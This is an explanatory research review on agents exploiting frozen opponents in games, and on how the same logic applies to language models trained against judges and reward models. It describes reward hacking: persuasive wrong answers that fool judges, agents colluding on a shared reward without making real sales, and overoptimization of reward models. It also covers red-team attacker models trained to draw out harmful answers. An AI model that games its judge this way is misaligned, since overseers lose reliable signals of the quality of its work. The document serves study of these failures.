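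The first game was a zero-sum version of laser tag, in which a player who is hit also loses a point. Adversaries needed on average fewer than 15 million training steps to outperform agents from ordinary self-play, which had themselves trained for 25 million. They needed almost twice as many steps against an agent that had trained with 80 opponents. But each opponent trained for as long as the main agent, so the whole population used 81 times as many training steps as the main agent alone.

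The population-trained agents' advantage was also temporary. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat them on average. Against the self-play agents, the adversaries' average score fell after about 20 million steps, so by the end of the experiment the self-play agents looked more robust. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training against the self-play agents was unstable. Those agents ranged from easy to hard to exploit, while the population-trained agents varied less.

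In the second game, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to infer it from the first player's movements. Here two opponents gave as much protection as sixteen. The original attack had not worked in this game until the researchers added a channel for messages that had no effect on the score. Adversaries learned to confuse their victims with these messages, which a perfect player would ignore.

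The number of opponents needed may depend more on how many broad strategies a game allows than on its board size. That would be encouraging for Go if its weaknesses fall into a few families, such as ring captures and gifts. But opponents that differ only in their random starting weights might all miss the same families. In Go, nine rounds of deliberate attack produced only ring captures, while the gift attack came from a separate run with a different starting point.

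### KataGo's robustness since 2024

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (December 2025) still uses the original attack, with its win rate above 97%, as a leading example of the weakness of trained game players. It also presents an alternative to victim-play, MADRID, which searches for situations in which a program plays badly. This is faster than training an opponent and works with more kinds of program.

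The 97% win rate was against a KataGo network from 2022, before any of the defences. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and the best adversary won 75% of games against it at 4,096 visits. That same month, KataGo's developers began releasing stronger networks with a larger design, which the researchers did not test because they would have had to change their software. Even if these networks resisted the published attacks, that would probably be weak evidence of robustness, since each earlier defended network also resisted the attacks it had trained on.

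## Language models trained against frozen language models

Unlike a Go program, which can play only Go, a language model can read the rules of a new game, do arithmetic and argue before it has played any games. Researchers often train language models on games to try to improve their reasoning on other tasks. They can therefore check what a model learned from an opponent by playing it against other opponents or by testing it on different tasks.

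### Kuhn poker against a frozen Gemini

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained small language models on three games played in text:

- Tic-tac-toe.
- Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player gets one card and can check, bet, call or fold.
- Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold. Each resource is worth different amounts to the two players, and each tries to end up with the more valuable holdings.

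In this version of self-play, one network plays both sides, and its instructions specify which side it is playing. It writes out its reasoning and then its move, and receives a reward of +1, 0 or −1 when the game ends. Because one side may have an advantage, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe, the algorithm keeps a running average of the reward for each side of each game and reinforces play that did better than that average. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank to almost nothing.

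The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on Kuhn poker against three fixed opponents. One moved at random, and the other two were the language models Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Training against the random opponent collapsed. Against the frozen Gemini, the learner's win rate rose from 0% at training step 16 to 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. In self-play, the learner's win rate against its version from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50% and 53%.

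| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average score on eight reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Kuhn poker against frozen Mistral | 29.6 |
| Kuhn poker against frozen Gemini | 33.4 |
| Imitating a larger model's winning games of Kuhn poker | 37.4 |
| Kuhn poker in self-play | 43.4 |

Liu and colleagues interpret the rise to 62.5% as "exploitation rather than continued learning". But a model that was getting better at poker would also win more often. For example, their own self-play model's average win rate over the three games rose from 12.5% to 67.4% against Gemini-2.0-Flash, which it had not trained against. A steady 50% in self-play doesn't show continued learning either, since Singh's network kept the same rate against its training partner while its play got much worse.

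Part of the increase from 0% may come from learning the rules. The untrained model won 21.5% of its Kuhn poker games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, while a program choosing moves at random won 31.3%. The untrained model's games also lasted fewer than two moves on average, which suggests that illegal moves ended many of them.

The benchmark scores are better evidence. The model trained against Gemini learned to beat it but scored slightly lower on reasoning than before training, while the self-play model gained 9.4 points. What the first model learned was therefore of little use for mathematics and science questions. It may still have learned to play poker well, because skill at a three-card game need not help with mathematics.

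The researchers could test this with cross-play, by playing the Gemini-trained model against Mistral, the self-play model and other opponents. If it beat Gemini but lost to players that Gemini beats, its gains would depend on Gemini's particular mistakes. Kuhn poker also allows a stronger test. It has only twelve decision points, so researchers could ask the model for its move many times at each, estimate the probability of each move and calculate the model's exploitability.

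### Negotiating with a frozen partner

*IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) did include a cross-play test, mainly on Deal-or-No-Deal, a game in which two players divide some books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The game isn't zero-sum, so a stubborn player can hurt itself as well as its partner.

The researchers trained Qwen-3.5-9B, a small language model, against either a frozen copy of the original model or DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much stronger one. In their own method, two networks learn together, each from its own reward. Each usually plays against the other's latest version and sometimes against an older one.

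Each percentage in the table is the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. The number after it is the policy's average earnings over all negotiations, where 1 would mean taking every item every time. These earnings were calculated for this report from the published deal rates and average value per deal, and they are closer to what training rewarded.

| Policy | With its training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With its own copy |
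|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against frozen Qwen | 89.7%, 0.68 | 79.4%, 0.29 | 59.6%, 0.19 | 56.3%, 0.34 |
| Trained against frozen DeepSeek | 86.4%, 0.53 | 88.4%, 0.52 | (its training partner) | 46.2%, 0.30 |
| Trained together, first network | 97.4%, 0.55 | 94.8%, 0.56 | 98.4%, 0.57 | 71.9%, 0.50 |
| Trained together, second network | 97.4%, 0.79 | 92.9%, 0.63 | 92.7%, 0.57 | 70.6%, 0.49 |

The policy trained against the frozen Qwen looks heavily specialized. It earned 0.68 with its training partner but only 0.29 and 0.19 with the two unfamiliar models, a much steeper fall than in its deal rate. Stronger models may concede less, but the DeepSeek-trained policy earned over 0.5 from both, so better results were possible. If the DeepSeek-trained policy were to earn much less than 0.68 against the frozen Qwen, that would show the Qwen-trained policy had learned something specific to Qwen.

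Wang and colleagues define "static-counterpart mismatch" as the drop in performance between the training partner and new partners. The DeepSeek-trained policy showed no such drop with GLM-5.2, which it had not trained with. It failed only with a copy of itself, reaching a deal less than half the time. The researchers take this as evidence that it had learned to exploit DeepSeek's habits.

If so, GLM-5.2 must share those habits. The policy may have learned to hold out for a good deal against partners that eventually give way, in which case two copies would both hold out and get nothing. Such a policy could do well against many opponents without being a good negotiator, like the chess program that wins by exploiting a common timing fault.

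Training both sides did not remove the problem entirely. The two networks that learned together reached a deal in 97.4% of negotiations with each other, but in only about 71% of negotiations with copies of themselves. As in laser tag, part of their success depended on habits that suited a particular partner. Those habits did little harm when the networks negotiated with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek.

The researchers also trained a sales agent to phone customers about cars and get permission to contact them again. To test it, they had GPT-5.5 play customers from 500 profiles, and the agent called each customer three times. The table gives the share of customers who agreed in at least one call.

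| Training of the 9B sales agent | Customers who agreed at least once |
|---|---|
| Imitation of real calls only | 62.8% |
| Against one frozen Qwen customer | 78.8% |
| Against one frozen DeepSeek customer | 84.6% |
| Against a pool of three frozen models | 64.2% |
| Together with a learning customer | 89.6% |

Here the pool of frozen partners failed, although pools had helped in air hockey, laser tag and StarCraft. Wang and colleagues suggest that what the agent learned from some customers interfered with what it learned from others. They conclude that variety cannot replace a partner that improves with the learner. But the pool-trained agent was only 1.4 points better than the agent it started from, so it seems to have learned very little, and the result is weak evidence about what a well-trained agent would gain from a pool.

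Training the customer as well as the sales agent caused new problems. When the researchers gave both sides one shared reward, the two developed conventions that raised the reward without producing real sales, and success fell to 38.0%. Separate rewards alone did not solve the problem. Unless the researchers also used older opponents and updated the customer on a slower schedule, the sales agent's reward began to collapse after about 25 rounds of training, and its speech became repetitive and formulaic.

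### Exploiting an opponent and exhausting it

A learner *exploits* an opponent when its gains depend on mistakes that other opponents don't make. It *exhausts* an opponent when it can learn almost nothing more from playing against it. In both cases the win rate may rise and then level off, but only exploitation is a reason to expect the learner to do badly against other opponents. A learner that has exhausted its opponent may just be undertrained, as Patwa's Big 2 agents seemed to be.

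Training against very strong opponents can also work poorly. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model play six different games against itself, a random player and tree-search programs of increasing strength. They scored each move by how often it led to a win, then trained the model to choose higher-scoring moves. Before training, the model won 56.6% of games against the random player, about half against itself and only 5.4% against the strongest search program.

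The model's win rate against four test opponents improved most when it trained on the self-play games. Zhang and colleagues found that lopsided games contain fewer different moves because the stronger side keeps winning in the same way. Against strong opponents, the model also found few good moves to learn from. Duplicating examples from games against a weak search program to match the number from self-play made the results worse, so the problem was too little variety rather than too few examples.

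Training against a fixed expert can make a model generalize less well than self-play does, even though an expert makes few mistakes to exploit. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods. A model trained on tic-tac-toe against an expert scored 88.0 when moving first, compared with 75.3 for a model trained by self-play. But in Connect Four, which neither model had practised, the expert-trained model scored 20.4 and the self-play model scored 30.7.

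A model trained on Kuhn poker against an expert scored zero in all five other games. Yuan and colleagues call this overfitting, which is fair in the broad sense, but it doesn't look like exploitation of the expert. A score of zero even in tic-tac-toe suggests that the model could no longer play other games at all, perhaps because it had stopped writing its moves in a valid form.

### A frozen writer of search problems

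Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, replaced the game with a contest over questions. One language model plays both a proposer, which writes questions, and a solver, which answers them with a search engine. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer receives an answer, such as a person's name, and searches for facts about it. It then writes a question to which that name is the answer.
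2. The solver tries the question without searching, using the documents the proposer found and a few irrelevant ones. If it fails, the system discards the question as faulty.
3. The solver attempts each remaining question several times, now doing its own searches.
4. The solver gets a reward for each correct answer. The proposer's reward is the share of attempts that failed.

The researchers then froze one side at a time. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over three benchmarks of general questions and four of multi-step questions.

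| Training | General questions | Multi-step questions | All seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 36.5 | 41.5 |
| Only the solver learns | 53.3 | 37.4 | 44.2 |
| Only the proposer learns | 57.3 | 30.0 | 41.7 |
| Both learn | 60.0 | 41.6 | 49.5 |

When only the solver learned, its reward quickly levelled off near 0.9. At that point the solver could learn little more from the questions, because the training algorithm reinforces an attempt according to how far its reward exceeds the average for the same question, and rewards vary little when most attempts succeed. If the solver succeeds with probability p, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9.

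Running out of useful practice explains why the solver stopped improving, but not why it got worse. On two benchmarks that Lu and colleagues tracked during training, its scores rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to overfitting, which is plausible because the solver may have adapted to how the frozen proposer phrased and built its questions. On average, the solver still finished above its starting point. Testing it on equally difficult questions from a different writer would help separate the two effects. An overfitted solver would do worse on these than on the proposer's questions, while one that had only run out of useful practice would do equally well.

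When both the proposer and the solver learned, the solver's reward rose, then dipped slightly because the proposer began writing harder questions. The solver kept its benchmark gains, so a model's reward can fall even when it has made real progress.

The improvement also depended on the check in step 2. Without it, training both sides gave scores of 49.5 on general questions and 36.7 on multi-step ones, barely above the untrained model. A proposer rewarded when the solver fails can write bad questions. Even with the check, the proposer could read five biographies and ask which person was born first. That question has a clear answer among the five documents but none in an open search. The irrelevant documents make this trick riskier for the proposer, and adding four of them raised the multi-step score from 38.2 to 41.6. An opponent that keeps learning is therefore useful only if something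 stops it from winning unfairly.

### Attackers and defenders

Developers also train one language model, the attacker, to write requests that make another, the defender, give harmful answers. They then train the defender to resist. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that training the two in separate phases leaves attackers fitted to outdated weaknesses and defenders always behind new attacks. In their method, Self-RedTeam, a single model learns both roles at once. Some requests are harmless, so the defender cannot win by refusing everything.

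An attacker trained against a frozen defender kept succeeding, but its attacks became more and more alike. When the researchers sorted the attacks into 35 known types, 86.3% fell into one. In self-play, no type accounted for more than 30%, and the attacks were 17.8% more varied in meaning. The theory of best responses would predict this narrowing, since an attacker with one reliable method against a frozen defender gains nothing from finding another. AlphaStar's designers reset their exploiters partly to avoid this kind of narrowing.

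The variety of the attacks is only indirect evidence that the weaknesses were outdated. A direct test would run the same attacker against later versions of the defender and measure how quickly its success rate fell.

The benefit of self-play is clearer for defenders. A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks became almost perfect against them but less reliable on new tests. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, self-play improved safety by an average of 17.33% over training on fixed attacks, when both also included ordinary fine-tuning. On one difficult benchmark of disguised harmful requests, the original model gave harmful responses 74.2% of the time, the defender trained on fixed attacks 50.5%, and the self-play defender 37.2%. But on another benchmark the two trained defenders were about equal, at 10.4% and 10.6%, and the self-play defender complied with slightly fewer harmless requests.

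Liu and colleagues also prove that every response is safe at a Nash equilibrium of the simplified game in which the attacker's loss is the defender's gain. The proof assumes that a refusal always scores zero and any unsafe response scores below zero, so the defender can secure an average of at least zero by always refusing. If some request still drew an unsafe response at equilibrium, the attacker could improve its result by sending that request every time, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

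Training on real language models may never reach an equilibrium. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge, which in the main experiments was WildGuard, a classifier that stayed frozen while both players learned. The researchers found improvements under other judges too, including a 31.3% average reduction in the success of automated attacks. But the proof guarantees only a good score from the judge used in the game, even if that judge mistakes some harmful responses for safe ones.

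## From opponents to judges: what the games predict

In game terms, training a language model on a frozen judge's scores is a search for a best response to that judge. If r(x, y) is the judge's score for answer y to prompt x, a best response is a policy whose answers have the highest average r.

This calculation does not include the true reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a judge compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score, in which case training does not favor the proof.

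Some of the researchers who attacked KataGo have themselves compared it to an AI overseer. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) consider a "helper AI" that scores a main system during training. They argue that if the helper has weaknesses like KataGo's, the main system will get a higher rating by exploiting them than by doing the task. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the same research group, FAR AI, describes exploiting the overseer as part of the main system's training objective. It subjectively rates the risk as high for reinforcement learning on a reward model and low to medium for imitation learning, where the system copies examples and gains nothing by fooling anyone.

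### An example with acceptance rates

Suppose a judge marks answers right or wrong, and the policy earns a point for every answer the judge accepts. The judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of ordinary wrong ones. The policy can write in two styles. In the careful style, 60% of its answers are right. In the persuasive style, only 20% are right, but the wrong ones sound convincing, so the judge accepts 70% of them.

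If a style is right with probability q, and the judge accepts a share t of its right answers and a share f of its wrong ones, the style's acceptance rate is qt + (1 − q)f.

- Careful: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58
- Persuasive: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74

Training therefore pushes the policy toward the persuasive style. As the policy switches, its proxy reward rises from 58% to 74% while its accuracy falls from 60% to 20%.

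The judge's accuracy also falls, even though the judge hasn't changed. It gives the correct verdict on 90% of careful answers but only 42% of persuasive ones. A developer who tested it on careful answers before training would have measured 90% and might have thought that good enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes more generally that a reward model can predict well on the answers in its original data but badly on those that optimization selects.

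Now suppose the developer uses a better judge, which differs only in its false-positive rate on persuasive answers.

| False-positive rate on persuasive answers | Acceptance rate of persuasive style | Style that training prefers | Accuracy of that style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | Persuasive | 20% |
| 55% | 62% | Persuasive | 20% |
| 50% | 58% | Neither | |
| 45% | 54% | Careful | 60% |

The persuasive style stops being advantageous once the false-positive rate falls below 50%. A better frozen judge can therefore remove an exploit while still missing almost half of the convincing mistakes.

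Improvements that stop short of the threshold still delay the persuasive style's takeover. A drop from 70% to 55% cuts the style's advantage from 16 points to 4. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares training to natural selection, where a type spreads in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. In the simplest model of this kind, the persuasive style would take over at a quarter of the speed.

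The policy's skill also matters. The original judge still accepts right answers most often, at 90%, and persuasion helps only because the policy can't produce enough of them. If careful work gave the right answer more than 80% of the time, the policy's acceptance rate would exceed 74% and switching to persuasion would not help.

A judge that errs at random is much less dangerous. Rad and colleagues analyse a judge with the same false-positive rate for every wrong answer. As long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and the policy sometimes finds a right answer, training drives the share of wrong answers toward zero, and the errors only slow this down. Experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) fit this result. The best test score during training was 0.892 with random errors in 5% of verdicts on both right and wrong programs, and 0.869 with errors in 30%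 of both, though each figure comes from a single random seed.

The judge in the example also accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, in either style, yet training makes the policy worse. The difference arises because the policy can choose its style but not whether its answer is right, and because the judge's false-positive rate depends on the style. The outcome depends on whether the policy can find the judge's errors and cause them at will. Something like the persuasive style occurs in practice. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a frozen judge accepted 65% of one model's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards, while the number of wrong answers barely changed.

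### Five predictions

If judges resemble opponents, the evidence from games leads to these predictions:

1. The judge's score and the true quality of the answers come apart. The score keeps rising while quality levels off or falls, which experiments on reward models measure as an overoptimization curve.
2. Answers tuned to one judge impress another judge less, just as the cyclic adversary won few games against Go programs other than KataGo.
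3. Policies take longer to fool a stronger frozen judge, or fool it less often. The same adversary won less when KataGo searched more deeply.
4. Fixing a judge's known failures leaves others, as it did with KataGo.
5. Varied or updated judges help, as mixtures of opponents did in laser tag and StarCraft.

Some of these predictions test the comparison between judges and opponents better than others. Scores should stop tracking quality whenever someone optimizes an imperfect measure hard enough, a pattern that economists and AI researchers call Goodhart's law, so we would expect this even without the evidence from poker and Go. We can learn more about whether judges behave like opponents by studying how exploits transfer between judges and how they survive repairs.

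The games give only qualified support for varied judges, since the pool of three frozen customers barely improved the car sales agent. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also warns against simply trusting a group of judges, because an exploit that works on one judge often works on others, and a policy could combine several exploits in one answer. The essay instead proposes periodically returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint and retraining it with the current judge. This approach could tolerate an exploit that worked on the judge once, as long as the same exploit didn't work again.

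### Where judges differ from opponents

KataGo's adversary can win only if KataGo loses, but a policy trained against a judge can also earn a high score by doing good work. Training can therefore raise the proxy reward and the true reward together. Even a policy that has overfitted to its judge may remain useful, unlike a poker counter-strategy that loses to seven programs. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that over-optimized policies often still wrote high-quality responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

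Researchers can turn judging into a contest, but only by giving the players opposing goals. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator learns to corrupt correct reasoning steps so that a reward model misses the errors, a goal that ordinary training doesn't include. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) add a critic that argues against the policy's answer. If the policy receives r, the critic receives 1 − r, so the two compete while the judge remains neutral.

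Language models also start out capable, whereas Wang and colleagues started their Go adversary from random weights, partly to encourage it to look for its opponent's weaknesses instead of just becoming a stronger Go player. For a language model, genuine improvement may be the easiest way to score higher.

Developers also often hold the model near its starting point. They train it to maximize

average r − β · (KL divergence from the starting policy),

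where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model uses the persuasive style in 1% of its answers, and training changes only how often it uses each style. With the original judge, the best policy under this formula multiplies the odds of the persuasive style by e^(0.16/β). For β = 0.1, it writes about 5% of its answers in that style, and for β = 0.02, about 97%. A strong enough penalty therefore contains the exploit without any improvement in the judge. But it would hold back a genuinely better style with the same advantage in score just as much.

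Judging may also be easier than playing. KataGo must choose well on each of a hundred or more moves, while a judge sees the finished answer and gives one verdict. People can often check a solution they couldn't have found, and the FAR AI essay acknowledges that recognizing an exploit may be easier than creating one. Some judges, such as proof checkers, make almost no errors on the question they check. If a judge made no errors, the best response to it would be good work, at least by that judge's standard.

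However, exploits may also spread more easily when a judge gives only one verdict. In a comment on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced Go player explains why the cyclic adversary did so poorly against other programs. The programs all misjudge the same final positions, but they choose different moves before reaching them. The adversary has memorized its own victim's habits and makes blunders that this victim never punishes. A written answer doesn't have to survive a long series of replies, so if two judges share a blind spot, an answer that fools one may fool the other unchanged.

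Early evidence is mixed on whether judges share weaknesses. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* reports a blind spot common to several families of judges, whereas *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* found different weaknesses in each reward model attacked. Those weaknesses transferred weakly in one case and not at all between two related models. Transfer probably depends on how similarly the judges misread an answer.

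A judge could even be easier to exploit than KataGo. A Go program is built to resist an adversary, and Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have already removed the easy exploits. A language model grading from a page of instructions may never have been given an answer designed to fool it.

Critics of the comparison mainly argue that the judge can be corrected during training. One reader of the FAR AI essay replied that ordinary training on human feedback doesn't need a reward model that can resist every attack. When the policy finds an exploit, its strange answers reach human raters, who mark them down, and the next version of the reward model learns from those ratings. The reward model only has to be right about the answers the current policy writes. On this view, a judge's weaknesses make training less efficient, because developers must collect more ratings, but don't make it fail.

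Gleave largely accepts this argument for ordinary training on human feedback. At worst, he replies, the policy would move from one exploit to the next, which would be useless but probably not very dangerous. But he cautions that the number of ratings needed could grow enormously if people have to correct most exploits one by one, and that retraining stops working when answers are too complex for people to judge. Their disagreement is therefore about the human raters. Retraining repairs a reward model if the raters recognize the exploit, but teaches it to accept the exploit if they are fooled too.

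Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, rejects the whole approach on other grounds in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*. Turner agrees that an AI system whose only goal is a high grade would search for errors in the grading, and considers an error-free grader extremely hard to build. But Turner thinks training can produce a system with good goals without such a grader. This argument concerns the goals a policy acquires, whereas the example above concerns only which answers training makes more common. A policy could write persuasive answers without having any goal that involves the judge.

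### The judge's errors and the gap in ability

"A stronger judge" can mean one that makes fewer errors, or one whose ability is closer to the policy's. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, separates two accounts of how quickly and thoroughly a policy learns to exploit its judge. This depends on the judge itself in the *judge account*, and on the difference in ability between judge and policy in the *gap account*. Kenton and colleagues express the gap account when they write that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy".

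The two accounts have different consequences for an overseer of fixed strength. If the gap in strength between policy and judge matters, a judge that works well today will become inadequate as policies improve, even if it judges any given answer as accurately as before. If only the judge matters, a more capable policy should exploit it about as quickly and thoroughly as the current one does.

In the acceptance-rate example, greater ability can make a policy either more or less likely to use persuasion. Getting better at the task increases the reward for careful work, and above 80% accuracy the policy abandons persuasion. But if the policy gets better at making mistakes sound right, the judge's false-positive rate rises and persuasion brings more reward. The gap account holds only if skill at persuasion grows faster than skill at the task, or at least fast enough to outweigh it.

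Changing only the judge can't distinguish between the accounts, because a weaker judge usually makes more errors and also widens the gap between judge and policy. Researchers have to vary the policy too, and compare pairs with similar gaps but different judges. Wang's experiments do this, and the results tend to support the judge account, but nearly all the judges are at least as large as the policies they score.

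## Learned reward models: overoptimization

People can't grade every answer that a policy writes during reinforcement learning. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human choices and train a reward model to predict them:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers take a pretrained language model, change its last layer so that it outputs a single number, and train it on thousands of these choices.
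3. They freeze the resulting reward model and train the policy to write answers that score highly.

If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, the predicted probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))).

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

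### The gold-model experiment

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true reward at every stage of training, which would take an enormous number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each frozen proxy and scored its answers with the gold model, whose score they defined as the true reward.

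They optimized with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the policy unchanged but draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-n, the KL divergence compares the chosen answers with the policy's ordinary ones. The usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n nats, though Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that this is strictly an upper bound.

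As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting policy's gold score is 0, these formulas fit the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b · log d)

The coefficient a sets the early gain, and b sets how fast that gain shrinks. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope approaches infinity.

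Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Answers to choose from | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2 and returns to zero at d = a/b = 4. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score from 22,000 gives no better quality than choosing from six, although the chosen answer's proxy score is much higher.

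With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further in KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of improvement or overoptimization. So we can't tell from the KL divergence which of two methods has optimized harder. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

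Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers outside the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than anyone wants. Random errors alone would not produce the fall. If the proxy score were the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, half of every gain in score would be real on average, so quality would keep rising, though more slowly than the score.

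This is the first of the five predictions from games, that score and quality diverge. However, the experiment measures only the gap between a proxy and its gold model, not the mistakes of the human raters whom the gold model replaces. Gao and colleagues also think their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warn that the formulas might not hold for models that can.

### Larger reward models and more data

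Larger proxy reward models were harder to overoptimize. The coefficient b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, and for reinforcement learning the same coefficient a fitted every size. In the worked example, lowering b from 0.25 to 0.2 would move the peak from the best of 147 answers to the best of about 1,400 and raise its height from 1 to 1.25. This fits the third prediction, that a policy takes longer to fool a stronger frozen judge. But there is still a peak as long as b is above zero.

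More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a developer should optimize with a given amount of data. They treat the problem as choosing the best of many items, with normally distributed qualities, from M noisy comparisons. If the policy may move at most K nats, they prove that the average gain in true reward can't exceed

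σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further can't raise this ceiling, and the developer risks overoptimization. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, this means that ten times as much data justifies choosing from about ten times as many answers.

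Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the highest gold score followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. The R² was 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M, and 0.571 for M. Returns therefore diminish steeply, but the data for that proxy don't determine the exact formula. For the larger proxies, √(log M) was more clearly the best fit.

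If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%. This slow growth limits how much overseers of fixed strength can achieve by supplying more comparisons when they can't supply better ones. However, Aouad and colleagues used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one, so their results may not carry over fully to reinforcement learning.

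### Does the policy's strength matter?

Gao and colleagues also compared a 6-billion-parameter policy with the usual 1.2-billion-parameter one, training both against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from training. But the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical for both. A second comparison, with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, gave similar results.

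This supports the judge account over the gap account, because a policy five times as large did not exploit the reward model more. But two sizes are too few to rule out a threshold beyond which stronger policies find new exploits, and Wang obtained mixed results when varying policy size. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against the same weak judge, which checked medical answers against lists of criteria. The larger policies wrote better answers, but the share of newly credited criteria that a reference panel rejected grew at a similar rate for all three sizes.

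*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), a study of story writing, gives some support to the gap account. Its reward models write their verdicts as text. "Thinking" judges reason before choosing between two stories, while "Answer-Only" judges give just the choice. The 32-billion-parameter gold model was trained on readers' votes on Reddit.

The gold score of an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around training step 130 against a Thinking judge with 4 billion parameters, compared with step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter policy. Two smaller policies were still near their peaks when the measurements ended at about step 460. This pattern is consistent with stronger policies exploiting the judge faster. But against an Answer-Only judge of the same size, the 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving until step 450 and reached the highest gold score in the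 study. Comparing policies by training step is also imperfect, since policies of different sizes may change by different amounts per step.

The size of the judge mattered more consistently. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, increasing an Answer-Only judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the average of the policy's five best gold ratings from 1467 to 1630 Elo. A judge can therefore benefit from growing beyond the policy's size. Thinking judges improved less steadily with size, and the 8-billion-parameter judge slightly outperformed the 14-billion-parameter one.

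### Accuracy on a fixed test

Thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often than Answer-Only judges when comparing human-written stories. Yet policies trained against Answer-Only judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate test, Raychev and colleagues saved a Thinking judge at several points in its training. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. As in the acceptance-rate example, a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not show how it would perform on answers optimized against it.

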